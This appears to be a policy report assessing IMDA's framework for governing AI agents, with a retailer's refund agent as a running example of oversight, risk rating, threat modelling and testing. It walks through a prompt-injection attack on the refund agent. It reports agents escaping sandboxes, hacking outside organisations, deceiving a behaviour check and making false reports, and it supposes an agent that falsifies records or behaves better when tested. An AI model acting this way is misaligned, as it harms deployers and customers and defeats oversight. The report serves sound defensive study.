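The rate at which people override an AI agent doesn't show how many of its errors they miss. Suppose clerks at two retailers each reject 1% of the refunds their agent approves. At the first, 1% of the approvals are wrong and the clerks catch them all. At the second, 10% are wrong and the clerks catch a tenth of them, so the retailer pays out nine wrong refunds for every hundred the agent approves.

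If clerks rarely override an AI agent's refunds, a retailer can plant errors to find out whether the agent makes few mistakes or the clerks miss them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known mistakes to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If the clerks reject only 10 of 50 planted errors, they probably miss most real ones too, and an override rate of 1% would suggest that about 5% of the agent's refunds are wrong. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the clerks rarely reject correct refunds. The payment software must also block any planted refunds that the clerks approve.

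Response times are another imperfect indicator. IMDA says that a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But people also worked faster with Hossain and colleagues' best display than with the full log, so response times may fall because a company has improved its approval requests. The retailer should compare times for similar cases and the same kind of request.

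IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. This could identify one careless reviewer, but not a team in which everybody has stopped checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles. If the queue exceeds that limit, the company must slow the agent, pause less important work or add reviewers.

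### How Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for approval

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to limit the number of requests its engineers receive from CodeBuddy, a coding agent that can plan, write, test and deploy software. Its case study for Version 1.5 gives these default settings:

| Action | Approval required |
|---|---|
| Reading files | None |
| Changing files | Yes, and the approval lasts for one session |
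| Running a command | Yes, and the approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Fetching material from the web | Yes |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Depends on rules to allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when a new server connects |

Engineers can tighten these settings for a project that handles sensitive data and relax them for a low-risk one, such as a prototype without access to live systems, but then someone has to notice when the prototype becomes a real product.

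The permanent approvals are the riskiest part, because a command can do more damage than a file edit. Tencent partly reduces this risk by monitoring for suspicious commands. If an engineer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This works only if the monitor flags the change as suspicious.

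Users of other coding agents also grant broad permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it tells the engineer that a long command will make a compressed backup of a database without changing the original. This helps an engineer who cannot read the command itself. But if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, it may make the same mistake in both. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts for the explanation from a separate record of what the software will do.

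Tencent's design is sensible, but the case does not show how well it works, because Tencent does not publish how often engineers reject requests or how many dangerous commands they approve. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced its own approvers' workload differently, by letting agents run some commands freely inside a sandbox.

### Who is responsible when several companies are involved

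Suppose the refund agent proposes a S$400 refund for a S$40 kettle and a clerk approves it. A developer trained the model that misread the order. A vendor built the agent on another company's platform and designed the summary the clerk saw. A payment provider's tool accepted the amount. The retailer decided how many cases the clerk had to review. Each can reasonably say that somebody else could have prevented the loss.

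IMDA calls this diffused accountability. In both versions of its framework, the deployer and the people overseeing the agent remain accountable. Version 1.5 also distinguishes companies that provide platforms from those that build agents on them, which makes it easier to assign duties in a contract. Who bears the loss from a wrong payment is partly a separate legal matter.

Accountability is difficult when deployers lack information about the agents they use. IMDA warns in Version 1.5 of the framework that a deployer may not know what information a vendor's agent relied on or how the vendor stores data. It advises deployers to ask for records of tool calls and access, and to restrict the agent or choose another product if the vendor cannot provide them. A large bank can insist on these records more easily than a small retailer can.

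Responsibility can also become unclear within one company. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, has a system that drafts sections of internal reports, and it divides responsibility for that system among four roles. The owner of the use case is accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

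This arrangement makes clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it does not protect the specialists from automation bias. They have to check text that the system produces in seconds, and PwC gives no figures for the errors they find. Blaming a specialist or a clerk for a missed error would be unfair if the company had given them too little time or hidden the relevant facts.

### Which agent acted, and for whom?

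To hold someone accountable, an organisation must know which agent acted and on whose behalf. Login systems designed for one person per account often cannot show this. The log records an employee's name when they open a file, but when the refund agent opens Mr Lim's order, it may record only "refund agent", without showing whether Mr Lim, Ms Tan or a fraudster prompted the agent.

Sub-agents make oversight harder. Suppose a manager asks her assistant agent to prepare a sales report, and it creates one sub-agent to collect the figures and another to email suppliers. If both use the manager's login, the emailing sub-agent can also open her confidential files, and the log lists both sub-agents' actions as hers. If a sub-agent creates further agents, she may not know they exist.

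In Version 1.0, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent where necessary. The organisation should also record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. Version 1.5 adds that the identity should be cryptographically verifiable, which makes it hard to fake. It also says that permissions should generally expire and not be transferable.

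Under these rules, the first sub-agent might be allowed to read sales figures for one hour, and the second to email three named suppliers. The log would show which sub-agent acted and link it to the manager. IMDA acknowledges that current systems, which use fixed permissions, do not handle this well.

In Parliament on 4 November 2026, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let different parties verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, supported the aims but did not commit to a national registry. She said the government would work with industry and assess whether one might eventually be needed.

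Lau said that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. She described several projects:

- MAS is developing a system with financial institutions and AI companies to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction, and to keep records that auditors can check.
- IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also help to identify agents.
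- GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them.

A shop could use a registry to check that an agent belongs to Ms Tan and may spend up to S$50, but not to check whether she read the request before approving it.

### When staff lose the skills to take over

Both versions warn that agents may take over the simple tasks through which new employees learn a job. In Version 1.5, IMDA adds that this threatens business continuity, because staff may no longer know how to do critical work when an agent fails.

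For example, a clinic's new receptionists may never have booked a scan themselves. If the booking agent goes offline, they may not know that some patients need a blood test first. They would also supervise the agent poorly while it was working, because they could not tell when it had missed a required blood test.

In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden faults. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it did not test whether using agents weakens skills, though one person in the researchers' earlier interviews felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

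IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practice to keep those skills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people. The retailer could have its clerks settle 5% of refunds themselves, without seeing the agent's proposal. This would keep the clerks in practice and let the retailer compare their decisions with the agent's.

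Even skilled staff may be too few to take over the agent's work during an outage. If a clerk needs six minutes to settle a refund, 400 refunds would take five clerks a full eight-hour day. A retailer that has kept only one clerk could settle 80 that day, so it needs to decide before an outage which customers to serve first.

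## How is the risk of a particular agent judged and limited?

A retailer should ask whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent before it works out how many clerks to keep. In Version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA advises organisations to weigh the risk of each proposed use against its benefits. Risk depends on how severe the harm would be (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood). Some tasks may be better suited to a deterministic workflow, which is software that always follows the same steps. For example, a simple program can refund the price if the warehouse scans a returned parcel within 30 days of the sale. The retailer would then need the agent only for disputed claims.

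### The risk factors

The last two factors in this table are additions in Version 1.5. The others also appear in Inside Privacy's summary of Version 1.0.

| Factor | Affects | IMDA's lower-risk example | IMDA's higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
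| Access to external systems | Impact | Sandboxed or internal tools | Sending data to outside services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database, or using a few set tools | Changing a database, or operating any screen |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a standard procedure | Choosing every step |
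| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Outside provider or operator (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | An agent built and run in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | One agent following a sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand work to one another |

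External systems appear twice because an agent can both send data to them and receive data from them. Sending data makes a fault more harmful, because the agent can leak the data or overload the recipient. Incoming data may contain a prompt injection, which makes a fault more likely.

IMDA gives no scale or weights, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. Companies also have to consider how the factors combine, because some factors make others worse and adding up the ratings could be misleading. For example, an agent with access to private data is much more dangerous if it also reads strangers' messages and can send email.

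### Rating the refund agent

Suppose the retailer first gives its agent wide powers. The agent can read every customer's records, change orders, refund any amount to any card, email any address and remember what it has read. The retailer then adds four limits:

- The order database returns only the records of the customer whose case is open.
- The payment tool refunds only the original card, and never more than the item's price or S$200, whichever is lower. A clerk decides on larger claims.
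- The email tool sends only to the customer's address on file.
- The agent follows a set procedure, can't edit orders and loses its memory when a case closes.

| Factor | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | High | High | The agent still pays out money |
| Sensitive data | High | Medium | It sees one customer's records at a time |
| Access to external systems | High | Medium | It can no longer email strangers |
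| Scope of actions | High | Medium | It can make small refunds but not edit orders |
| Reversibility | High | High | The retailer still can't recall a payment or an email |
| Autonomy | High | Medium | It follows a procedure, and a clerk decides on large claims |
| Task complexity | Medium | Medium | Complaints are as varied as before |
| Exposure to external systems | High | High | It still reads messages from strangers |
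| Outside provider | Medium | Medium | A vendor still supplies the agent |
| System complexity | Low | Low | There is only one agent |

The limits lower only four of the ten illustrative ratings, and three of those four concern impact. The agent is as likely as before to receive a malicious complaint, but it can do less damage if the complaint deceives it.

### What a S$200 cap leaves out

Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. With a cap of S$200 per refund, those errors cost at most S$1,000 a day:

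1,000 × 0.005 × S$200 = S$1,000

The actual loss would usually be lower, because many of the wrong refunds would be for cheaper items. But five errors a day is an average, and if errors are independent, the agent would make more than ten on about five days a year.

Errors that share a cause are a much bigger problem, because the cap limits the size of each error but not the number. A fraudster who finds a complaint that deceives the agent can send it again from other accounts, and 300 successes would cost up to S$60,000. If an update makes the agent misread the refund policy, all 1,000 refunds could be wrong, at a cost of up to S$200,000.

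A limit on the daily total would help. If genuine refunds average S$60, the retailer pays out about S$60,000 on an ordinary day and might set the limit at S$80,000. An attacker who starts early in the day could still use up the S$80,000 and leave genuine customers waiting until the next day.

The calculation also counts only money the agent should not have paid. It leaves out emails that reveal private information and customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

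### Threat modelling

An average error rate is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers look for the cases in which an agent fails. Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how somebody could compromise a system. IMDA names three common threats to agents in Version 1.5: memory poisoning, misuse of tools and compromise of privileges. A useful threat model describes how each could happen to a particular agent. For the refund agent before the retailer added limits, one such attack might go as follows:

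1. A fraudster buys a S$15 phone case to get an order number.
2. He sends a complaint containing a fake note from head office, which states that his order belongs with Mr Lim's.
3. The agent requests Mr Lim's order from the database.
4. It emails the order to the fraudster.

The retailer can now look for a control at each step. It can't prevent the first step, because the fraudster is an ordinary customer. A filter might catch the fake note in the second. The database limit reliably blocks the third, because the software takes the customer's identity from the login, not the complaint. The email limit doesn't block the fourth, because the fraudster's own address is on file. Without the threat model, the retailer might have relied on the email limit alone.

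### Taint tracing

IMDA also recommends taint tracing, mapping a system's workflows to see where untrusted data can travel. The method comes from software security. A programmer marks data from an untrusted source, and anything computed from it, as tainted, then checks whether any tainted data reaches a sensitive operation.

The customer's complaint is tainted, and the refund agent's model reads it alongside everything else. Nobody can reliably tell which words influenced the output, so the retailer has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as tainted, including its emails, its notes in the customer's file and its summary for the clerk.

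Following those outputs may reveal unexpected routes for customers' text. Suppose a second agent reads the customer files every Friday and writes a report for managers. It reads the refund agent's notes, which may repeat an instruction from a complaint, but the retailer might consider it safe because it never receives messages from customers. The clerk's summary is also tainted, so a dishonest customer may influence the text meant to help the clerk catch him.

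The agent has to read the complaint before deciding on a refund, so the retailer can't keep all tainted data away from the payment tool. But the retailer can limit which details the tool accepts from the agent. The tool should get the card and the item's price from the order record, and only the decision to refund from the agent.

IMDA refers readers to CSA for instructions on both methods. Version 1.5 cites a draft of CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. According to CSA's page of 17 June, the agency released the addendum for public consultation. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore had commented on the draft in January, welcoming taint tracing and the illustrated workflow maps but asking for more guidance on how to apply the method (AmChamSG, 2026).

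### Why IMDA prefers software limits to instructions

In Version 1.5, IMDA recommends that companies, where possible, build systems that prevent an agent from taking a prohibited action rather than rely on telling it not to, especially for riskier actions. If software blocks a tool, the agent can't use it, whatever it has read or misunderstood. Instructions also tend to differ between users, while a system can apply the same limit to all of them. Earlier evidence supports this advice. At the simulated banks, where the payment tool did not enforce the approval rule, agents broke the rule in 16% of the attempts in which they paid.

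The two approaches would look like this for the refund agent:

| Aim | Instruction in the prompt | Limit in the software | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid large losses | "Never refund more than S$200" | The payment tool rejects larger amounts | Many wrong refunds below S$200 |
| Protect other customers | "Look up only the customer who wrote" | The database returns only that customer's records | The agent reveals internal notes about that customer |
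| Pay only after a return | "Check that the parcel has arrived" | The payment tool requires a warehouse scan | The parcel contains a brick |
| Avoid insulting customers | "Be polite" | No fixed rule covers every insult | A second model checks the email but misses some |

The last row illustrates an exception. IMDA says a safeguard that uses a model may work best when a risk is hard to define in fixed rules. It recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

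Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, used both kinds of safeguard in TracyAI, an agent that answers long questionnaires about a company's security. In its case study for Version 1.5, the company says early versions of the agent gave wrong answers when they drew on expired policies, or on old questionnaires that cited them. It organised the documents by version, expiry date and topic so that software selects only current and relevant ones, rather than telling the agent to check the dates.

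An answer based on up-to-date documents can still be wrong, so a second model checks whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence. Automated scores provide another check. If an answer still fails after three rounds of revision, the software stops the agent. Cyber Sierra says that TracyAI cut a task that took more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a Hong Kong financial institution, but gives no error rate.

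A company can also build the required order of steps into the software. The bank OCBC does this with agents that help its subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, document where clients' wealth came from. The agents extract figures, draft a memo and check it, but only when a predefined workflow starts them. They can't approve a client, and staff review the work after the agents assess the documents and again at the end. This limits the harm from a wrong figure, although a reviewer could still miss the error.

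### Least privilege and isolated environments

Data could leave the refund agent by 12 routes, from any of four sources through any of three outgoing channels. Least privilege would reduce the 12 routes to four. The agent can work without staff notes or payment records, because the payment tool can look up the card itself. The retailer can also use fixed text for the payment reference. This leaves customer and order records as sources, and email and the courier's booking form as channels.

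Limiting an agent's information may make it less useful. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, gives its internal system of 26 agents as much information as possible. In its case study for Version 1.5, the company says this lets the agents warn engineers when an upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. Strict least privilege would probably prevent such warnings, because the engineers' agent would not see the marketing plans.

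Stability Solutions is more careful with Howard, its public-facing agent. Howard has a separate memory, and the internal agents choose what goes into it. This is safer than giving Howard access to everything, but it depends on the internal agents recognising sensitive information. A fixed list of public documents would be more reliable, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

IMDA also recommends running high-risk tasks, such as executing code, in an isolated environment with limited access to networks and data. The refund agent does not write code, but customers may send it files. The retailer could open these files in a sandbox with no internet connection, so that a malicious one can't reach the order database. The retailer also needs a way to take the agent offline quickly.

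An isolated environment limits risk only if the agent can't get out. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations, as Chee reported in the Straits Times. A retailer should therefore test the boundaries itself, for example by telling the agent to open an outside website and checking that the attempt fails.

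### Dayos's three tiers of IT tickets

Companies can also vary an agent's freedom according to the type of request. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. In its case study for Version 1.5, the company says it first rated every type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used these ratings to place each type in one of three tiers.

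| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the user confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between programs | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
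| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Updates to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

No engineer checks Tier 1 tickets in advance, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. The agent records its reasons and a confidence score for each action. Dayos says the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs.

The tiers save engineers' time for tickets where a mistake would matter more. But Dayos is too optimistic in calling every Tier 1 action reversible. If an impostor requests a password reset, the impostor is also the user who confirms the agent's proposal. Dayos can change the password back, but if the impostor reads confidential files before the next audit, it can't undo that. Password resets would be safer in Tier 1 if separate software verified the user's identity first.

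The boundary between tiers can also be hard to draw. An access request belongs in Tier 1 and a permission change belongs in Tier 3, but granting access often means changing somebody's permissions. The agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so it could mistake a Tier 3 ticket for a Tier 1 ticket. Dayos could prevent the worst consequences by withholding the tools for Tier 3 work, so that the agent couldn't carry out a ticket it had misjudged in this way.

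The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels by how much they can decide and do. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's technical architects and may need testing. MSD is also building software that checks agents' actions against its policies as they run, and it will not allow the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

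### GovTech's phased rollout

A gradual rollout limits the harm from faults that testing has missed. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech combined all three when it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025. It added Claude Code in April 2026.

In the first phase, GovTech let only its own employees use the assistants, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. It also barred the assistants from connecting to MCP servers while it built central logging, set up a process for connecting to approved servers, and had testers attack its safeguards.

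The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published Version 1.5. GovTech planned to add developers at other government agencies first, then outside vendors and contractors. It would also allow approved MCP servers in stages, starting with the design tool Figma.

Some of the controls also proved too awkward in the first phase. To use MCP servers, developers had to set up isolated environments on their own computers. GovTech replaced these with the assistants' built-in sandboxes and a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. The new controls are easier to use, so developers may be less likely to avoid them. But they also make GovTech more dependent on outside providers, which is one of the risk factors that IMDA added in Version 1.5.

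The retailer could start by giving its agent 5% of refunds, or 50 a day. Even if every one were wrong, the S$200 cap would limit the loss to S$10,000 a day, compared with S$200,000 with a full rollout. However, a small rollout takes longer to reveal rare faults. To be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the retailer would need roughly 600 correct refunds in a row, which would take 12 days.

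Dayos and GovTech describe their own systems, and Dayos also sells the platform on which it built the agent. Neither ran a controlled trial. A trial could have randomly assigned similar tickets to the agent or to engineers and compared their mistakes. Dayos reports savings but no error rate, and GovTech doesn't give the number of incidents for either phase. The two accounts are good evidence that organisations can put these limits into practice, but they don't show how much harm the limits prevent.

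### IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, requires more work from the deployer because it was released with few security controls. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, describes explosive growth in the use of OpenClaw since November 2025. People can use it to draft emails and coordinate schedules, or extend it to answer customers and collect data from a company's internal dashboards.

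IMDA based its advice on the experience of GovTech, CSA, Grab, Microsoft and others. It recommends that organisations not use OpenClaw in its default form in mission-critical systems, and not install it on anyone's main work or personal device if that device holds sensitive data. They should give the agent its own accounts and passwords, and restrict which messaging channels it can use. Before deployment, they should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work. Afterwards, they should log every action and avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long.

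The advice on accounts is especially useful. If OpenClaw uses an employee's own email account, it can read years of messages, and colleagues can't tell which replies the employee wrote. With a separate account, it can read only what people send or forward to it. The advice on supervision is harder to follow, because people want a personal assistant agent to work without being watched. A properly restricted OpenClaw may save a small company too little time to be worthwhile.

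IMDA also warns of "supply chain risks from third-party skills". Skills are add-ons that give the agent new abilities. A company that checks OpenClaw itself may still install a harmful skill. The case study is guidance, and IMDA does not measure how many incidents its recommendations would prevent.

### Monitoring and later changes

IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what should trigger an alert and how to respond. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require stopping the agent until someone investigates. If the refund agent normally pays out S$6,000 an hour and the payment software halts it at S$12,000, an attacker could obtain about 30 false refunds of S$200 in an hour before the agent stops. An attacker who obtained only 20 an hour would not trigger the alert, so the retailer would still need its daily limit.

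Organisations should also record an agent's activity at several points, in logs that nobody can delete. If the refund agent pays the wrong amount, its messages, reasoning and tool calls may show whether it misread the complaint, made a bad plan or entered the wrong figure. Important records are hard to find quickly because agents produce so many, so IMDA recommends concentrating on high-risk activities, such as payments and database changes.

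Changing the agent can make earlier tests out of date. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for larger ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately. But a small edit can have large effects. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, changing the prompt's emphasis was enough to raise prices. The retailer should at least repeat its main tests after every edit and require its vendor to announce model updates in advance.

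### The four-step testing guide

IMDA's testing guide of October 2026, the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*, extends a January kit for chatbots and similar applications. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne. The retailer could apply them as follows:

1. **Identify risks.** The retailer lists what could go wrong, such as a refund for the wrong item or a reply that reveals another customer's order.
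2. **Design tests.** It creates an order with a S$40 kettle and a S$400 coffee machine, a complaint with planted instructions and a payment tool that stops responding.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** It checks the amount paid, and also which records the agent opened and whether it followed the procedure.
4. **Monitor and retest.** It watches the agent in use, adds new kinds of failure to the tests and repeats them after changes.

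The third step requires testers to examine the whole run. A test of the result alone would miss an agent that opened Mr Lim's file before refunding the correct S$40. The agent that gave away a seller's address (Meta's Muse, according to Chee) could also have passed a test that checked only whether it had arranged a visit. Testers should also check that safeguards work, for instance by asking for S$201 to confirm that the payment tool blocks the request.

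In Version 1.5, IMDA already recommended running the same test several times and with small changes, because an agent may respond differently each time. It also advised making the test environment as realistic as possible without letting an unproven agent affect real systems. For the retailer, this means testing the agent on a copy of the order database with invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money.

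The guide draws on work by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the programme in which Knovel tested CDL's chatbot. IMDA consulted companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Their practical experience is valuable, but some of them sell agents and so have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

A retailer without the skills to run such tests can hire a specialist. On the day it announced the guide, IMDA also named the first five companies accredited under a programme run by its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular testing skills, so a company accredited for one kind of test may not be qualified for another. It does not certify the agents that the company tests.

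### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. IMDA states in Version 1.5 that some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate. With all its limits in place, the refund agent could still pay a dishonest customer S$200, reject an honest claim or include an internal note in an email.

The retailer can compare part of this risk with the benefit. If a clerk needs six minutes to settle a refund, 1,000 refunds a day take 100 hours. At S$20 an hour, the agent saves S$2,000 a day in wages, while its errors cost up to S$1,000. That leaves at least S$1,000 a day to cover the agent's own cost and occasional attacks. A single attack costing S$20,000 would use up to 20 days of that remainder.

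A leak of personal data does not fit this comparison. The retailer may decide to risk its own money, but much of the harm from a leak falls on customers such as Ms Tan and Mr Lim, who have not agreed to risk their privacy. IMDA recommends telling users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how it uses their data, and giving them a human contact. Customers could then take a sensitive complaint to a clerk, but this would help only if the retailer did not pass the complaint to the agent.

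## How complete is the framework's list of risks?

A retailer that uses IMDA's list to assess its refund agent will look mainly for the risks on that list. The five outcomes cover nearly every failure described so far, from the S$400 refund to the deleted databases. But IMDA says little in either version of the framework about agents that pursue aims their deployers did not set, agents that hide what they are doing, or people who deploy agents to do harm.

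### Comparison with three other lists

IMDA's diagram of an agent's parts comes partly from GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. For fuller coverage of security threats, IMDA refers readers of Version 1.5 to OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of software security risks. IMDA's definition of an agent draws on the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments. The 2026 edition of that report covers general-purpose AI as a whole, not just agents.

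| List | How it sorts risks | Agents that pursue other aims or deceive people | People who use AI to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, Version 1.0 | Five harmful outcomes and two system-level risks | Not in the chapter on risks | Only as attackers on a deployer's agent |
| IMDA, Version 1.5 | The same five outcomes, with a longer section on systemic and multi-agent risks | Only related problems, such as collusion | Mainly as attackers on a deployer's agent |
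| GovTech | By the agent's components, design and capabilities | Yes, as poor alignment of the model | Mainly as attackers on a deployer's agent |
| OWASP | By type of threat | Yes, as misaligned and deceptive behaviour | Mainly as attackers on somebody else's agent |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, as one of its three main categories |

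The comparison is a little unfair to IMDA, because a list of outcomes can cover causes it does not name. If the refund agent emails Mr Lim's records to a stranger, the result is a data breach whether the agent made a mistake, was manipulated by a prompt injection or pursued a goal of its own. In that sense, the five outcomes leave out very little. But a deployer also needs to know which causes to test for, and those IMDA gives are mostly malfunction and compromise.

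IMDA could have added more from OWASP's list of threats. The three common threats that IMDA names in Version 1.5 (memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise) are the first three of the 15 in the original 2025 edition of OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. IMDA did not carry over the seventh, misaligned and deceptive behaviour. OWASP's later top ten for agentic applications, which IMDA lists as further reading, has an entry for rogue agents. A large bank's security team will probably follow those references, but a small retailer may never open an annex with dozens of links.

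A framework can name this risk briefly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* includes "misaligned task execution" among the new risks for its public servants to consider. In a footnote to Version 1.0, IMDA cited the World Economic Forum on "potentially misaligned interactions" between agents but did not develop the point in the main text.

### What Version 1.5 includes about an agent's aims

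Four passages in Version 1.5 come close. IMDA warns that an agent may misinterpret what the user wants, that pricing agents may collude without instructions, and that several agents together may behave in ways nobody predicted. It also tells deployers that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully describe its actions.

None of these quite describes an agent that understands its instructions but does something else. Suppose the retailer tells the refund agent to settle complaints fairly and to keep the number of open cases below 20. An agent that misunderstands might close the wrong case, and clearer instructions would help with that. An agent that pursues the number for its own sake might close Ms Tan's case without paying her and record that she had withdrawn the complaint. The retailer might not find out that the record was false until Ms Tan wrote again.

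In Version 1.5, IMDA suggests asking an agent to summarise its understanding, logging its reasoning and using agents to monitor other agents. These measures help against honest mistakes, but they work less well if an agent gives a false account of itself or if the monitoring agent shares its aims. Logs that the agent cannot edit and limits built into the payment software do not depend on the agent's honesty.

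Tests before deployment are also less reliable if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the retailer takes 600 correct test cases as evidence of an error rate below 0.5%, but the agent recognises 90% of them as tests and handles those more carefully. Only the other 60, which the retailer cannot identify, show how the agent normally behaves, and 60 correct cases are consistent with an error rate of almost 5%.

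IMDA recommends making test environments as realistic as possible because agents have to cope with real-world situations. Realism would also make tests harder for agents to recognise, though IMDA doesn't give this as a reason. A deployer who knew about this second reason might also hide a few test cases among the agent's real work, just as the retailer could plant errors to test its clerks.

### Does this gap matter yet?

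The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, and tried to deceive a check on their behaviour. Within weeks, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, cited the case as a sign of agents' emerging risks.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases and reported three incidents, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. Claude models had reached the live internet from a third party's testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three outside organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but it does not estimate the rate for agents in ordinary use, which have different tasks, tools and limits.

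Anthropic said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulated exercise. If so, these incidents are closer to what IMDA calls erroneous actions than to an agent pursuing its own aims, because the models were doing what they thought the exercise required. OpenAI's agents are harder to explain that way, because they knew the attack was out of bounds.

An article in Just Security, a US journal on law and national security, treats the incidents as real-world evidence that misalignment and multi-agent failures are "a present reality" in AI hacking. It calls them warning shots that people can learn from while little harm has been done. The claim about present risk seems right for agents with strong hacking skills, but the incidents don't show that a booking or refund agent will start to pursue its own aims. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research prototype under unusual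 test conditions.

Deployers should worry more about false reports, which agents have already made in tests of routine work. One agent denied a leak, and another invented a payment confirmation. Neither case proves that the agent intended to deceive, but a false report can harm the deployer either way. IMDA could cover this risk by adding a sixth outcome to its list, such as "misleading accounts of the agent's own actions".

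### Three replies on IMDA's behalf

IMDA wrote the framework for deployers. A deployer such as a retailer cannot retrain a model that has learned to deceive, because only the developer can do that, so a chapter on the causes of deceptive behaviour would be of little practical use to it. However, the retailer does choose which model to use. In Version 1.5, IMDA already advises organisations to ask outside suppliers about their agents' capabilities and handling of data. It could also advise them to ask for the results of deception tests and to check whether those results change with a new version of the model.

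The second reply is that limits on access reduce harm whatever its cause. The refund agent cannot pay S$5,000 through a tool capped at S$200, whether it has misread the order or is pursuing a goal of closing the case. This is the best defence of IMDA's approach, and a reason to focus most of the effort on such limits. They protect less well against an agent that searches for gaps in them, because it may quickly find one that random mistakes would rarely expose.

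Suppose a programming fault lets one in every 1,000 possible payment requests get past the cap. An agent that sends five random wrong requests a day would get past the cap about once in 200 days. An agent that tried every possible request, at 200 an hour, would do so within five hours. The retailer should therefore count blocked attempts as well as wrong payments. In Version 1.5, IMDA recommends alerts for attempted unauthorised access and repeated failed tool calls. Those alerts would catch the second agent, although IMDA does not discuss why an agent might make such attempts.

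IMDA plans to revise the framework and has invited readers to point out missing risks. It took four months to produce a version with a new section on multi-agent risks, which is quick for a government document. The latest update to Version 1.5 is dated 5 June, before the July attack, so the omission is easier to excuse in that version than it would be in the next.

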